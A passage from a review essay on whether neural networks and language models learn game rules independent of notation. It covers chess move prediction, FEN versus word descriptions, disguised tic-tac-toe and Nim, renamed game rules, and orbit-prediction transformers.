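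Walker and Lyons tested the explanation by restricting A. A diagonal A can only rescale each number in h and can't move anything from one place to another. Replacing SLiCE's blocks of eight numbers with a diagonal matrix lowered accuracy on the length-matched random games by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on size. The diagonal networks were also smaller, but size can't be the whole reason, because a SLiCE network with 18.6 million parameters scored 94.4% while a diagonal one with 27.2 million scored 91.3%. Mamba-3 beat the less expressive Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 points.

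The cleanest comparison leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Gated DeltaNet normally allows A to have negative eigenvalues, which let an update reverse the sign of a stored quantity. Forbidding negative eigenvalues lowered accuracy by up to 8 points at the three smaller sizes but raised it by 0.15 points at the largest.

Recurrence therefore helps, but its advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. At six layers, the transformer beats SLiCE on the shortened random games, and the twelve-layer transformer of Toshniwal and colleagues beat an LSTM on human games. Small differences among the large networks are weak evidence, because the confidence intervals account for the choice of test games but not for variation between training runs.

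### Legal moves on strange boards

In a different experiment, the network receives the position and outputs a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and used the engine Stockfish to find the best move in each. Their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess. This rating doesn't show that the transformer learned which moves are legal, because their program let it choose only among legal moves.

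Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed that restriction. They trained a transformer of the same size to take a FEN string as input, with one symbol for every empty square, and predict the best of 1,968 possible moves, legal or not. Before training, they deleted about 2.5 million positions in which a player had either more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise when a pawn promotes, so the deleted positions are legal but absent from the training data.

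They then tested it on ordinary positions, on the kinds of positions they had deleted, on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. The table gives the percentage of the network's moves that were legal, that matched Stockfish's first choice, and that were among Stockfish's ten best.

| Positions | Legal | First choice | Top ten |
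|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.50 | 96.88 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.30 | 94.24 |
| Puzzles of the deleted kinds | 99.60 | 67.70 | 92.93 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.20 | 30.49 | 43.12 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.60 | 30.60 | 50.46 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45 | 22.73 | 88.80 |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.20 | 2.00 | 13.80 |

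The puzzles are the best evidence that the rules carry over. The network made four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles of the deleted kinds, and all four moved a pinned piece, which exposed the king to attack. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network usually avoided this mistake.

The Chess960 score provides little evidence of how well the network handles pieces on unusual squares. The pawns always start on their normal squares, so a program that played d2d4 every time would score 100%. The network made 925 legal moves, 851 with pawns and 74 with knights, and 34 illegal ones.

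The crowded boards are a better test of that. White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, while Black has only a king. A player starts with two knights and can promote at most eight pawns, so no legal game can give White more than ten knights. Legal moves are easier to choose on these boards in one respect, because a lone king can't pin anything or give check. White mostly needs to move each piece in the right way and avoid squares occupied by its own pieces. The network still failed about one time in ten.

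### Knowing the rules and playing well

On the crowded boards, the network still followed most of the rules but lost nearly all its skill, and its choices were close to random. If a board has 60 legal moves, a player choosing at random would pick Stockfish's first choice 1.7% of the time and one of its top ten 17% of the time. The network's rates were 2% and 13.8%.

However, agreement with an engine is a poor measure of skill when many moves are equally good. With an army of knights and rooks against a bare king, White may have many winning moves, but the engine still ranks one of them first. At the start of a Chess960 game there are at most 20 legal moves. The engine and the network both rarely advance a pawn only one square, which leaves about 12 serious candidates, so landing in the top ten is almost automatic. The puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have just one good move.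 Agreement on the puzzles fell only from 70.5% to 67.7% when the positions were of a kind the network had never seen.

The gap between following the rules and playing well is clearer in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, 99.92% of its moves were legal and it scored 61% of the available points. In Chess960, 99.36% were legal, but its score fell to 36%. Its Lichess ratings in the two variants were similar, at 1550 and 1571, which Mészáros and colleagues attribute to human opponents also relying on memorised openings. The tournament is the better comparison because the network faced the same engines in both variants. The 2026 version of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, emphasises this gap more and describes the network's rule-following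 as robust and its strategy as more limited.

Weak play on strange boards can also come from imitating weak players, as Karvonen's network seems to have done after random openings. His probe for player strength classified 99.4% of those games as played by weak players. A network trained on an engine's best moves isn't trained to imitate weak players, so its loss of skill on strange boards is more direct evidence that its skill depends on familiar positions.

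How far the rules carry over also depends on the training data. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained 25-million-parameter networks on FEN strings paired with best moves and tested them on checkmate puzzles. A network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on 54,681 positions from games between engines. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of position, but the puzzle set was also more than 200 times larger, and the second network trained long enough to repeat each example thousands of times. With so few examples repeated so often, a network may memorise the answers whatever kind of position it is trained on. Training a network on as many engine positions as there were puzzle positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

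### General language models on three grades of familiarity

Nobody outside the companies that train general language models knows exactly which positions were in the training text. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated it instead. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players
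- positions after ten random moves by each side, none of them in the database
- boards with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

They gave each model the position in FEN and asked for the best move. The table shows the percentage of answers that were legal moves. The GPT figures are for moves in UCI notation, and the Claude and Gemini figures are for moves in SAN.

| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
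|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0 | 79.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.8 | 91.8 | 48.4 |

Every model did worst on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position and checking whether a move is legal requires no judgement.

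The rules are the same on these boards but harder to apply. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the openings. A move that follows the way a piece moves is usually legal when the player is not in check, but most such moves are illegal in check, and finding a legal one requires detecting an attack that may come from the far side of the board. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards occurred when the player was in check.

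Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o made illegal moves more often on the random boards (51.7%) than after random moves (32.7%). But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move on only 0.9% of the random boards without a check, or about two positions in 230, compared with 21.9% of those with one. Except for the rules about check, it seems to have applied the rules reliably to boards unlike anything in its training text.

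Claude's score is also low because Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its answers on the random boards reached the limit. Leaving those out raises its share of legal moves from 28.0% to 45.7%, though the remaining positions may be easier. The models date from 2023 to early 2026, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how later models would perform.

The quality of the legal moves fell too. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). In the common openings, the legal moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. On the random boards, no GPT model did better than random legal moves without reasoning at length. Some decline was to be expected, since even Leela Chess Zero, which made no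 illegal moves, lost 4 centipawns on average in its best group of positions and 54 in its worst.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per opening position and 17,000 per random board. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each extra token brought a smaller relative improvement on the random boards, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. But reasoning also raised the share of legal moves on the random boards from 35.0% to 87.6%, which retrieval can hardly explain because the boards are new.

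A researcher can also keep the positions and change the rules. In atomic chess, a capture causes an explosion that removes nearby pieces. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under standard rules on identical boards. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move fails under the new rules and then played it anyway. The effect appeared only on boards selected so that ordinary chess habits would mislead.

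### What a given position leaves untested

When the network from Mészáros and colleagues plays a game, an ordinary chess program updates the board after each move and writes out a new FEN string. The network's 99.92% rate of legal moves therefore measures how well it picks legal moves from a given position, but doesn't test whether a network could keep track of the pieces through a list of moves.

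The step it does test involves a little of the transition rule, because the network has to consider the board after a move to reject one by a pinned piece. But it does this one move at a time, and a mistake in one position can't carry over to the next.

FEN does not record earlier positions, which also affected play. Mészáros and colleagues' network drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess, which they attribute to its inability to detect that a position is about to occur for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for repetition to their program.

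Walker and Lyons's networks, by contrast, compute the board from the moves but aren't required to identify legal moves. A network that predicts the next move from the earlier ones has to do both. When such a network fails in an unusual game, as Balogh and Jelasity's networks often did after random openings, the results from FEN make it more plausible that the cause is an error in tracking the pieces. Those results can't confirm this, because the networks differ in size, training data and task.

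A direct comparison would be to train two networks of the same size on the same games to name the legal moves, one from the moves so far and the other from the position in FEN. If both were then tested on positions from random games, the difference between their error rates would measure how much error tracking the board adds, and the FEN network's error rate would measure how far the rules it learned had failed to generalize.

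## General language models given the same position in different forms

Outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial language model or read its activations, but they can give it the same position written in two ways and compare its answers. This tests encoding invariance directly because the same network processes both versions. Some of these experiments also change the position or the text of the rules, and their results seem to conflict until one separates these changes.

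### Chess as a text to continue

ChatGPT first became known among chess players for its illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* pointed out that the model could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt.

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the model each game as an unfinished PGN record, with headers naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and used the next move it wrote as its move. The model played at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one, while GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making several illegal moves. A note later added to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* gives the instruct model's rating as 1800 to 2000 Elo.

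The model came closest to making an illegal move because of a notation problem. Carlini's colleague castled kingside on move 30, so the prompt ended with "30. O-O", and the model continued with "-O", which changed the colleague's move to queenside castling, "O-O-O". Carlini fixed this by adding a space after the move in this one case.

Carlini also tested the model on Lichess puzzles, giving it the PGN of the game that each puzzle came from. He then used a program to construct legal but absurd games that ended in the same positions. With these histories, the model did only half as well. It may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak and imitated them, or it may have lost track of the board. Karvonen's later experiments support the imitation explanation for his own network. Carlini's scores don't show which explanation is right for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. A model that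 imitates weak players should still make mostly legal moves, but he counted illegal moves and bad moves alike as failures.

In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight tested several language models at chess against Stockfish on its lower settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, surprisingly, seemed able to compete with Stockfish. Dynomight's explanation a week later, as summarised by Willison (2024), was that presenting the game as a chat makes a model's moves much worse. After a lot of work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play nearly as well as the instruct model. A poor result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do with another.

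Researchers have since built benchmarks around particular notations. Cooper's PGN2FEN (2025) gives a model the moves of a game and asks for the resulting position in FEN. As with the positions that Harang and colleagues collected from GPT-4o, a wrong answer may only mean that the model has trouble writing FEN. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) removes the need to track moves by giving newly generated positions in FEN and asking for the best move. No model had reached 40% when Epoch AI published it on 10 December 2025. But a benchmark with a single input format can't show how many failures come from misreading the position and how many from choosing the wrong move.

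### One position in FEN and in words

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to score chess positions in centipawns, always from White's side, and checked whether the scores stayed consistent when they changed the input. The models, run in November 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo. Each test had 500 pairs of inputs.

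A small position can illustrate four of the changes. White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, Black has a king on g8 and a knight on c6, and it is White's move. Let v be the correct score. The FEN strings below leave out the last four fields.

| Change | What the model reads | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| None | `6k1/8/2n5/8/8/8/8/3R2K1 w` | v |
| Words instead of FEN | White to move. White: king g1, rook d1. Black: king g8, knight c6. | v |
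| Left and right mirrored | `1k6/8/5n2/8/8/8/8/1K2R3 w` | v |
| Colours swapped | `3r2k1/8/8/8/8/2N5/8/6K1 b` | −v |
| Board rotated by 180° | `1K2R3/8/8/8/8/5n2/8/1k6 w` | v |

Only the description in words gives the same position in another form. The mirrored, swapped and rotated boards are different positions in the same notation, and their scores follow from the original's because the rules are symmetric. A model could therefore give the same answer for a position in every notation and still fail on these boards.

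Most models scored positions fairly consistently when the format changed. GPT-5.1's scores for the two formats were within 300 centipawns of each other (roughly the value of a knight or bishop) for 97.4% of the 500 positions. Grok was the least consistent, at 54.2%. The description came from a template and contained everything in the FEN string, so missing information can't explain the differences. Some of the differences may be random. The researchers sent each input only once, so they could not measure how much a model's score varies for identical text.

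The next table gives the average difference between the two scores, in centipawns, adjusted for the change of sign when the colours are swapped. It leaves out pairs in which the model refused to answer, gave no response or reported a forced checkmate.

| Model | Words instead of FEN | Mirrored | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 181 | 217 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 196 | 199 |
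| Kimi K2 Turbo | 36 | 95 | 368 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 121 | 235 | 254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 747 | 777 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 476 | 517 | 786 |

Every model was most consistent when only the format changed. But the positions in that test came from the first 8 to 20 moves of real games, counting each player's moves separately, while those in the mirror and colour tests came from random play. Early positions are usually close to equal, which makes consistency easy. A program that always answered 0 would be consistent on all four tests without reading the positions. The models' average distance from Stockfish's score was also much smaller on the early positions (112 centipawns for GPT-5.1, against 359 on the mirror set). The researchers would need to describe the random positions in words too before they could compare a change of format with a change of position.

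Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse test, using pairs of positions one move apart whose FEN strings look nearly identical but whose Stockfish scores differ by at least 80 centipawns. A model that judged positions by how the string looks would miss these differences. GPT-5.1 did best, but the size of the change in its score still differed from Stockfish's by 298 centipawns on average. That figure is hard to interpret without the average change in Stockfish's score, which is the average error a model would make if it scored both positions the same.

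### Board formats in whole games

*LLM CHESS* compared board formats in complete games against an opponent that moved at random. By default, a model can request the board and receives it as a diagram of Unicode chess symbols. The researchers replaced this diagram with an ASCII diagram of letters or with FEN, and ran 30 games for each setting. The table gives the share of the available points that each model scored, with half a point for a draw. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting.

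| Board format | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode diagram | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| ASCII diagram | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| FEN | 95.0% | 63.3% |

The format seems to have mattered for o4-mini and hardly at all for Grok 3 Mini, though with only 30 games per setting, chance could account for part of the difference. o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% when it could no longer request a list of legal moves, although this should have made the game harder. Its score rose to 96.7% when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose a move. A poor score with one format may therefore reflect how the model handles a particular sequence of requests rather than the format itself.

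The diagrams may also differ from FEN in more than their symbols. In *LLMs vs Chess*, Ozsvald (2026) mentions an "inverted board for black" among the odd choices in a paper that used the same kinds of opponents. If the Unicode diagram in *LLM CHESS* was upside down for a model playing Black, the low score with that diagram might reflect the board's orientation. FEN also includes the side to move and the castling rights, which a plain diagram omits.

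### The board turned upside down

The models did by far the worst on rotated boards in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The share of the 500 pairs in which a model's two scores were within 300 centipawns of each other ranged from 1.6% for DeepSeek to 10.6% for Grok.

Rotating the board preserves a position's value only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and neither player can castle. The researchers played random moves from the starting position and then removed all the pawns. In 223 of the 500 pairs, a player could castle in the original but not in the rotated version. But the researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish scored the two versions within 80 centipawns of each other, so the loss of castling can't explain many differences of over 300 centipawns.

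The positions were a bigger problem, because every model scored them less accurately than any others even before the rotation. Average errors ranged from 453 centipawns for Claude to 1,340 for Grok. Two scores with errors that large will often differ by more than 300 centipawns, even without a rotation.

The refusals are better evidence that the rotation hurt the models' performance. The researchers had told the models to return no score for an illegal position. Every position was legal, but the six models together gave no score for 355 of the 3,000 inputs before the rotation and 1,367 after it. In 818 of the refusals on rotated boards, the model gave as its reason that one side had more than one king. Claude's output, for example, listed white kings on d1 and e1. Each board had exactly one king of each colour, so these models had misread the string.

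Rotating a board reverses the whole first field of its FEN string. Black's pieces usually come first in this field and White's last, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king stood on the seventh or eighth rank. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the usual order. This explanation fits the refusals well, but it fits GPT-5.1's results less clearly. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs, and the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of them. It may have misread the boards, or read them correctly and evaluated them badly.

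A system can have a correct board and still score equivalent positions inconsistently. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero store the exact position of every piece, but Hu and colleagues report that earlier researchers found they also score symmetric positions differently. Stockfish becomes much more consistent when it searches deeper. The phantom kings are stronger evidence of an incorrect board than the inconsistent scores are, because they are mistakes about the position itself.

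Describing the rotated boards in words would help to find the cause, because a list of squares has no usual order of ranks for the rotation to disrupt. If the phantom kings disappeared, they would have come from misreading FEN. Any inconsistency left in the scores would then come from how the models judge unusual positions.

### Tic-tac-toe without the board

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found that models played tic-tac-toe about equally well in its usual form and disguised as a number game. In the number game, two players take turns claiming an unclaimed number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

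To see why this is the same game, put the numbers in a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so three in a line always wins. The equivalence also requires that no other three numbers win. The sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that add up to 15 are

{1, 5, 9}, {1, 6, 8}, {2, 4, 9}, {2, 5, 8}, {2, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 8}, {3, 5, 7}, {4, 5, 6}.

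There are eight of them, and the square has eight lines, so the two lists match exactly.

More generally, a disguise is a one-to-one map φ from the states and actions of one game to those of another. It must preserve legal moves and results, and it must satisfy

φ(T(s, a)) = T′(φ(s), φ(a)),

where T and T′ are the two transition rules. Making a move and then translating the board has to give the same result as translating first and then making the move.

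Tactics carry over too. Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 1. The first player then takes 2, threatening to complete 2 + 5 + 8, so the second has to take 8. That threatens 1 + 6 + 8, and the first player blocks it by taking 6. Now the first player holds 2, 5 and 6 and can win with either 4 (4 + 5 + 6) or 7 (2 + 6 + 7), and the second player can take only one of them. On the grid this is a fork, in which the player holding the top corners and the centre threatens two lines at once. A model could find it by arithmetic alone, without using the grid.

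In a harder version, Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number, so players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. In another, players cross a river 15 units wide, and each must cross in exactly three jumps, using lengths they have claimed. A smaller change kept the grid but replaced X and O with B and W and left out the name of the game.

Nine models played 100 games per version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of optimal moves, excluding positions where every move was optimal, and the average number of tokens the model wrote per move.

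| Model | Ordinary game | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River | Tokens per move, ordinary / river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 | 7,248 / 15,518 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 | 2,245 / 8,825 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 4,220 / 6,484 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 1,899 / 5,462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 5,069 / 11,962 |
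| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 | 2,471 / 4,923 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 807 / 3,588 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 876 / 2,172 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 3,772 / 13,868 |

Replacing X and O with B and W changed no model's rate by more than 2.5 points. The rate fell by more than five points in only five of the 36 combinations of four disguises and nine models. Several models did better at the sum-to-15 game than at tic-tac-toe, perhaps because magic squares are a well-known puzzle.

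But the exceptions are large. On the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's share of mistakes rose from 4.4% to 29.7%, and Qwen 3.5's from 5.1% to 27.9%. Rada and Lisý call the failures idiosyncratic because no disguise hurt every model. The story may mislead some models because in a real crossing every jump would count, while in this game a player with four lengths can win using only three of them.

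They also checked summaries of the models' reasoning to see how often a model named the hidden game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its summaries for the sum-to-15 game and 26% for the sum-to-30 game, but it played both equally well. It named the game in 19% of its summaries for the river story, where it played much worse. Recognising the game therefore doesn't seem to determine how well this model plays, although a model may recognise a game without naming it.

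The results for Nim, where players take stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses, were similar. Perfect play in Nim mostly follows one formula. Write the pile sizes in binary and combine them with exclusive or (XOR), which gives a 1 in each place where an odd number of piles have a 1. If the result is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play, except near the end, when no pile has more than one stone and only the number of piles matters. The researchers' starting piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 give

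001 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 101 ⊕ 111 = 000,

so the second player can always win. In the hardest disguise for most of the affected models, players add stones to piles until each reaches a target size. The formula still works if a model uses the number of stones missing from each pile. GPT-OSS fell from 98.0% to 91.7% optimal moves in this version and GPT-5 mini from 99.3% to 96.1%, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 remained nearly perfect.

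These three models can also fail badly in a familiar game. In Connect Four with its usual rules and notation, each lost all ten of its games to a search program of moderate strength, failing to plan far enough ahead.

### Rules with meaningless names

Rada and Lisý explained each disguise in ordinary language, which gives a model many clues. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, removed most of those clues. They used 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a logical notation in which a rule might state that a square becomes empty when a player moves a piece away from it. The prompt contained the complete rules. They then replaced names such as "cell" and "capture" with numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2"), unrelated dictionary words ("chair", "forest") or random strings, and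 left the logic unchanged.

Unlike a network trained from scratch, a general language model has already learned a lot about the word "capture", so replacing that word removes information. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model wrote exactly the right state after five rounds of moves.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
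| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro still got most states exactly right when names were replaced with random strings, but GPT-OSS lost at least three-quarters of its correct answers under every renaming. Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini but not for GPT-OSS. All four models did worst with dictionary words, probably because the words' usual meanings interfered. The researchers think placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" are easier to confuse than random strings.

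The percentages of exact answers probably overstate the harm from renaming in some cases. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers overlapped more with the correct facts when the game used random strings (0.898) than when it used the original names (0.865). An answer in the wrong format scored zero on both measures, even if the model had understood the rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly made syntax errors in one game with its original names. In checkers, it gave the exact state 90% of the time with placeholders and 65% without them.

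Familiar names can also cause mistakes. In a game about farming, the written rules accidentally left out what happens to a player's old goods when the player buys or grows something else. The Gemini models filled the gap with a rule based on how farms and markets usually work, and so predicted the wrong state. A model that follows the written rules exactly should give the same answer whatever the names are.

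The effect of renaming also grew as the models predicted further ahead. With placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of exact answers was about 9 points lower after one round of moves and 18 points lower after ten. Small errors in tracking the symbols would produce this pattern, because a wrong fact in one state leads to more wrong facts in the next.

### A failed move in three notations

When a program rejects a model's move, it usually adds the move and an error message to the transcript and asks again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured in October 2026 how this record changes the probability of repeating the move. The position stays the same and the prompt shows it again, so a move that was illegal before is still illegal. For a failed move a and a context C, the measure is

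G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C with the failed attempt).

A positive G means that the record made the move less likely, as it should.

G averaged −1.38 per token in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello across eight small chat models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). For a one-token move, that makes the failed move about four times as likely as before. Nearly all of the effect came from having the move in the transcript, since a neutral reply ("Move received.") had almost the same effect as an error message. The effect varied widely between models. It was by far the largest in Qwen3-0.6B, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the move.

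Gumaan wrote each move in three notations. In Connect Four, the fourth column was "4" in the short notation, "drop a disc into column 4" in the long one and "3" in the numbered one, which counts from zero. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had an average G per token of −0.76 in the short notation, −0.20 in the long one and −0.59 in the numbered one. The long notation looks the least harmful per token because its effect is spread over more tokens. If a phrase has seven tokens, −0.20 per token adds up to −1.4 for the whole move, nearly twice the effect for a one-token move in the short notation. As with perplexity, the ranking of notations can change depending on whether one measures per token or per move.

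The direction of the effect depended on how likely the move was at first. Most of Gumaan's test moves were initially very unlikely, and the record made them more likely. When the failed move was among the model's top three choices, the record made it less likely, with an average G of +1.34 per token. Notation also affects a move's initial likelihood, and some of notation's apparent effects on G changed direction when Gumaan accounted for that likelihood.

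In another version, the record described the failure without giving the move, for example by stating that the chosen column was full. This removed about three-quarters of the average effect. The two records aren't quite equivalent, because the description doesn't always identify the move. Still, these small models seem to respond more to the string in the transcript than to the fact it reports. Gumaan didn't test larger models or models that reason before answering.

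### Translating before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning can turn an unfamiliar form into a familiar one before it chooses a move. In the sum-to-15 game, it can draw the magic square, mark the numbers each player holds and look for lines. In Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, Qwen3-8B also often drew a board after receiving a FEN string. In Rada and Lisý's experiment, the models wrote 1.5 to 4.4 times as many tokens per move for the river story as for ordinary tic-tac-toe, which suggests that such translation is common.

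The tic-tac-toe disguises suit this method well because the prompt explains the new rules, the board has only nine squares, and the model can check each step of the translation by adding three numbers. Translating a FEN string with 20 pieces gives a model many more chances to make a mistake. Five of Hu and colleagues' six models answered without written reasoning, so they could not work through the rotated boards one rank at a time. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason and still failed on the rotated boards. It also ran out of tokens in 144 of its 6,000 requests across all the tests. These results can't show whether reasoning helps, because only one model used it and nobody ran any of the six both with and without it.

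Encoding invariance is defined only by a model's answers, so a model that translates correctly every time is invariant. The invariance then belongs to the network together with the text it writes, and the network's immediate prediction may still depend heavily on the notation. This matters when a user limits the length of the reasoning or needs a quick answer. It also matters for claims about world models, because a correct written translation doesn't show that the two forms produce similar activations.

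A model that recognises the river story as tic-tac-toe may use a strategy it has memorised, as Rada and Lisý acknowledge, but to apply that strategy it first has to work out which squares correspond to the jumps each player has claimed. Choosing the right move in most positions is therefore good evidence that the model can recover the state from an unfamiliar description, even if it relies on memory for everything after that step.

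Finding that a model plays optimal moves equally often in each version of a game is weaker evidence of invariance than finding that its answers match in each position. Comparing the versions position by position would be simple in tic-tac-toe, but the researchers let each game develop separately.

The translation may also vary from one attempt to the next. In a separate experiment, Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a memory of earlier games and had it look up positions similar to the current one. When it searched by the original text of the position, it almost always found a position it had stored. When it searched by its own description of the position in words, it sometimes failed to find it, because its descriptions of the same position were not similar enough.

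Limiting the models' reasoning would show how much they depend on translation. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano chose an optimal move 73.1% of the time at the low reasoning setting, using about 1,055 tokens per move, and 88.0% of the time at the high setting, using about 7,248. Rada and Lisý ran the disguised games only at the high setting, where a model can make up for a difficult description by writing more. At the low setting, it might make more mistakes instead.

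The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, which Rada and Lisý tested by August 2026. All three play tic-tac-toe so well that testing them on another disguised version of the game would reveal little. Chess positions from random play, given in FEN and in words and then rotated, would be a much harder test, provided the models could reason at length and the researchers sent each input several times.

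## Planetary orbits and the tokenisation of space

A general language model given a chess position in an awkward format can often translate it into a familiar one. A network trained from scratch on planetary orbits has no familiar format to translate into, so the way researchers write the coordinates may affect what it learns.

Orbits are also useful because two good theories of them exist. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted planets' positions accurately but applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived these rules from a law of force that also covers tides and falling objects. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like Kepler's rules, something like Newton's law, or neither.

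### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Each sequence starts with a token that gives the time interval, a week or six months, and then lists the positions of the bodies at that interval. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, using the 7,000 bins per coordinate described earlier.

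The network's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always predicts the planet's current position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet instead of its next position. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the true force at 1% of the points. The network predicted the forces badly, although one that already worked with forces should need few examples. As a control, they gave the same examples to a simple program that is given the true state and averages the forces at the two most similar labelled points, and it predicted the forces well.

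A larger test used 10,000 systems and only the strength of the force. The researchers ran a *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula, to relate the network's predictions to the two masses and the distance r. From the control program's predictions, the search recovered Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². From the network's, it returned formulas such as

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

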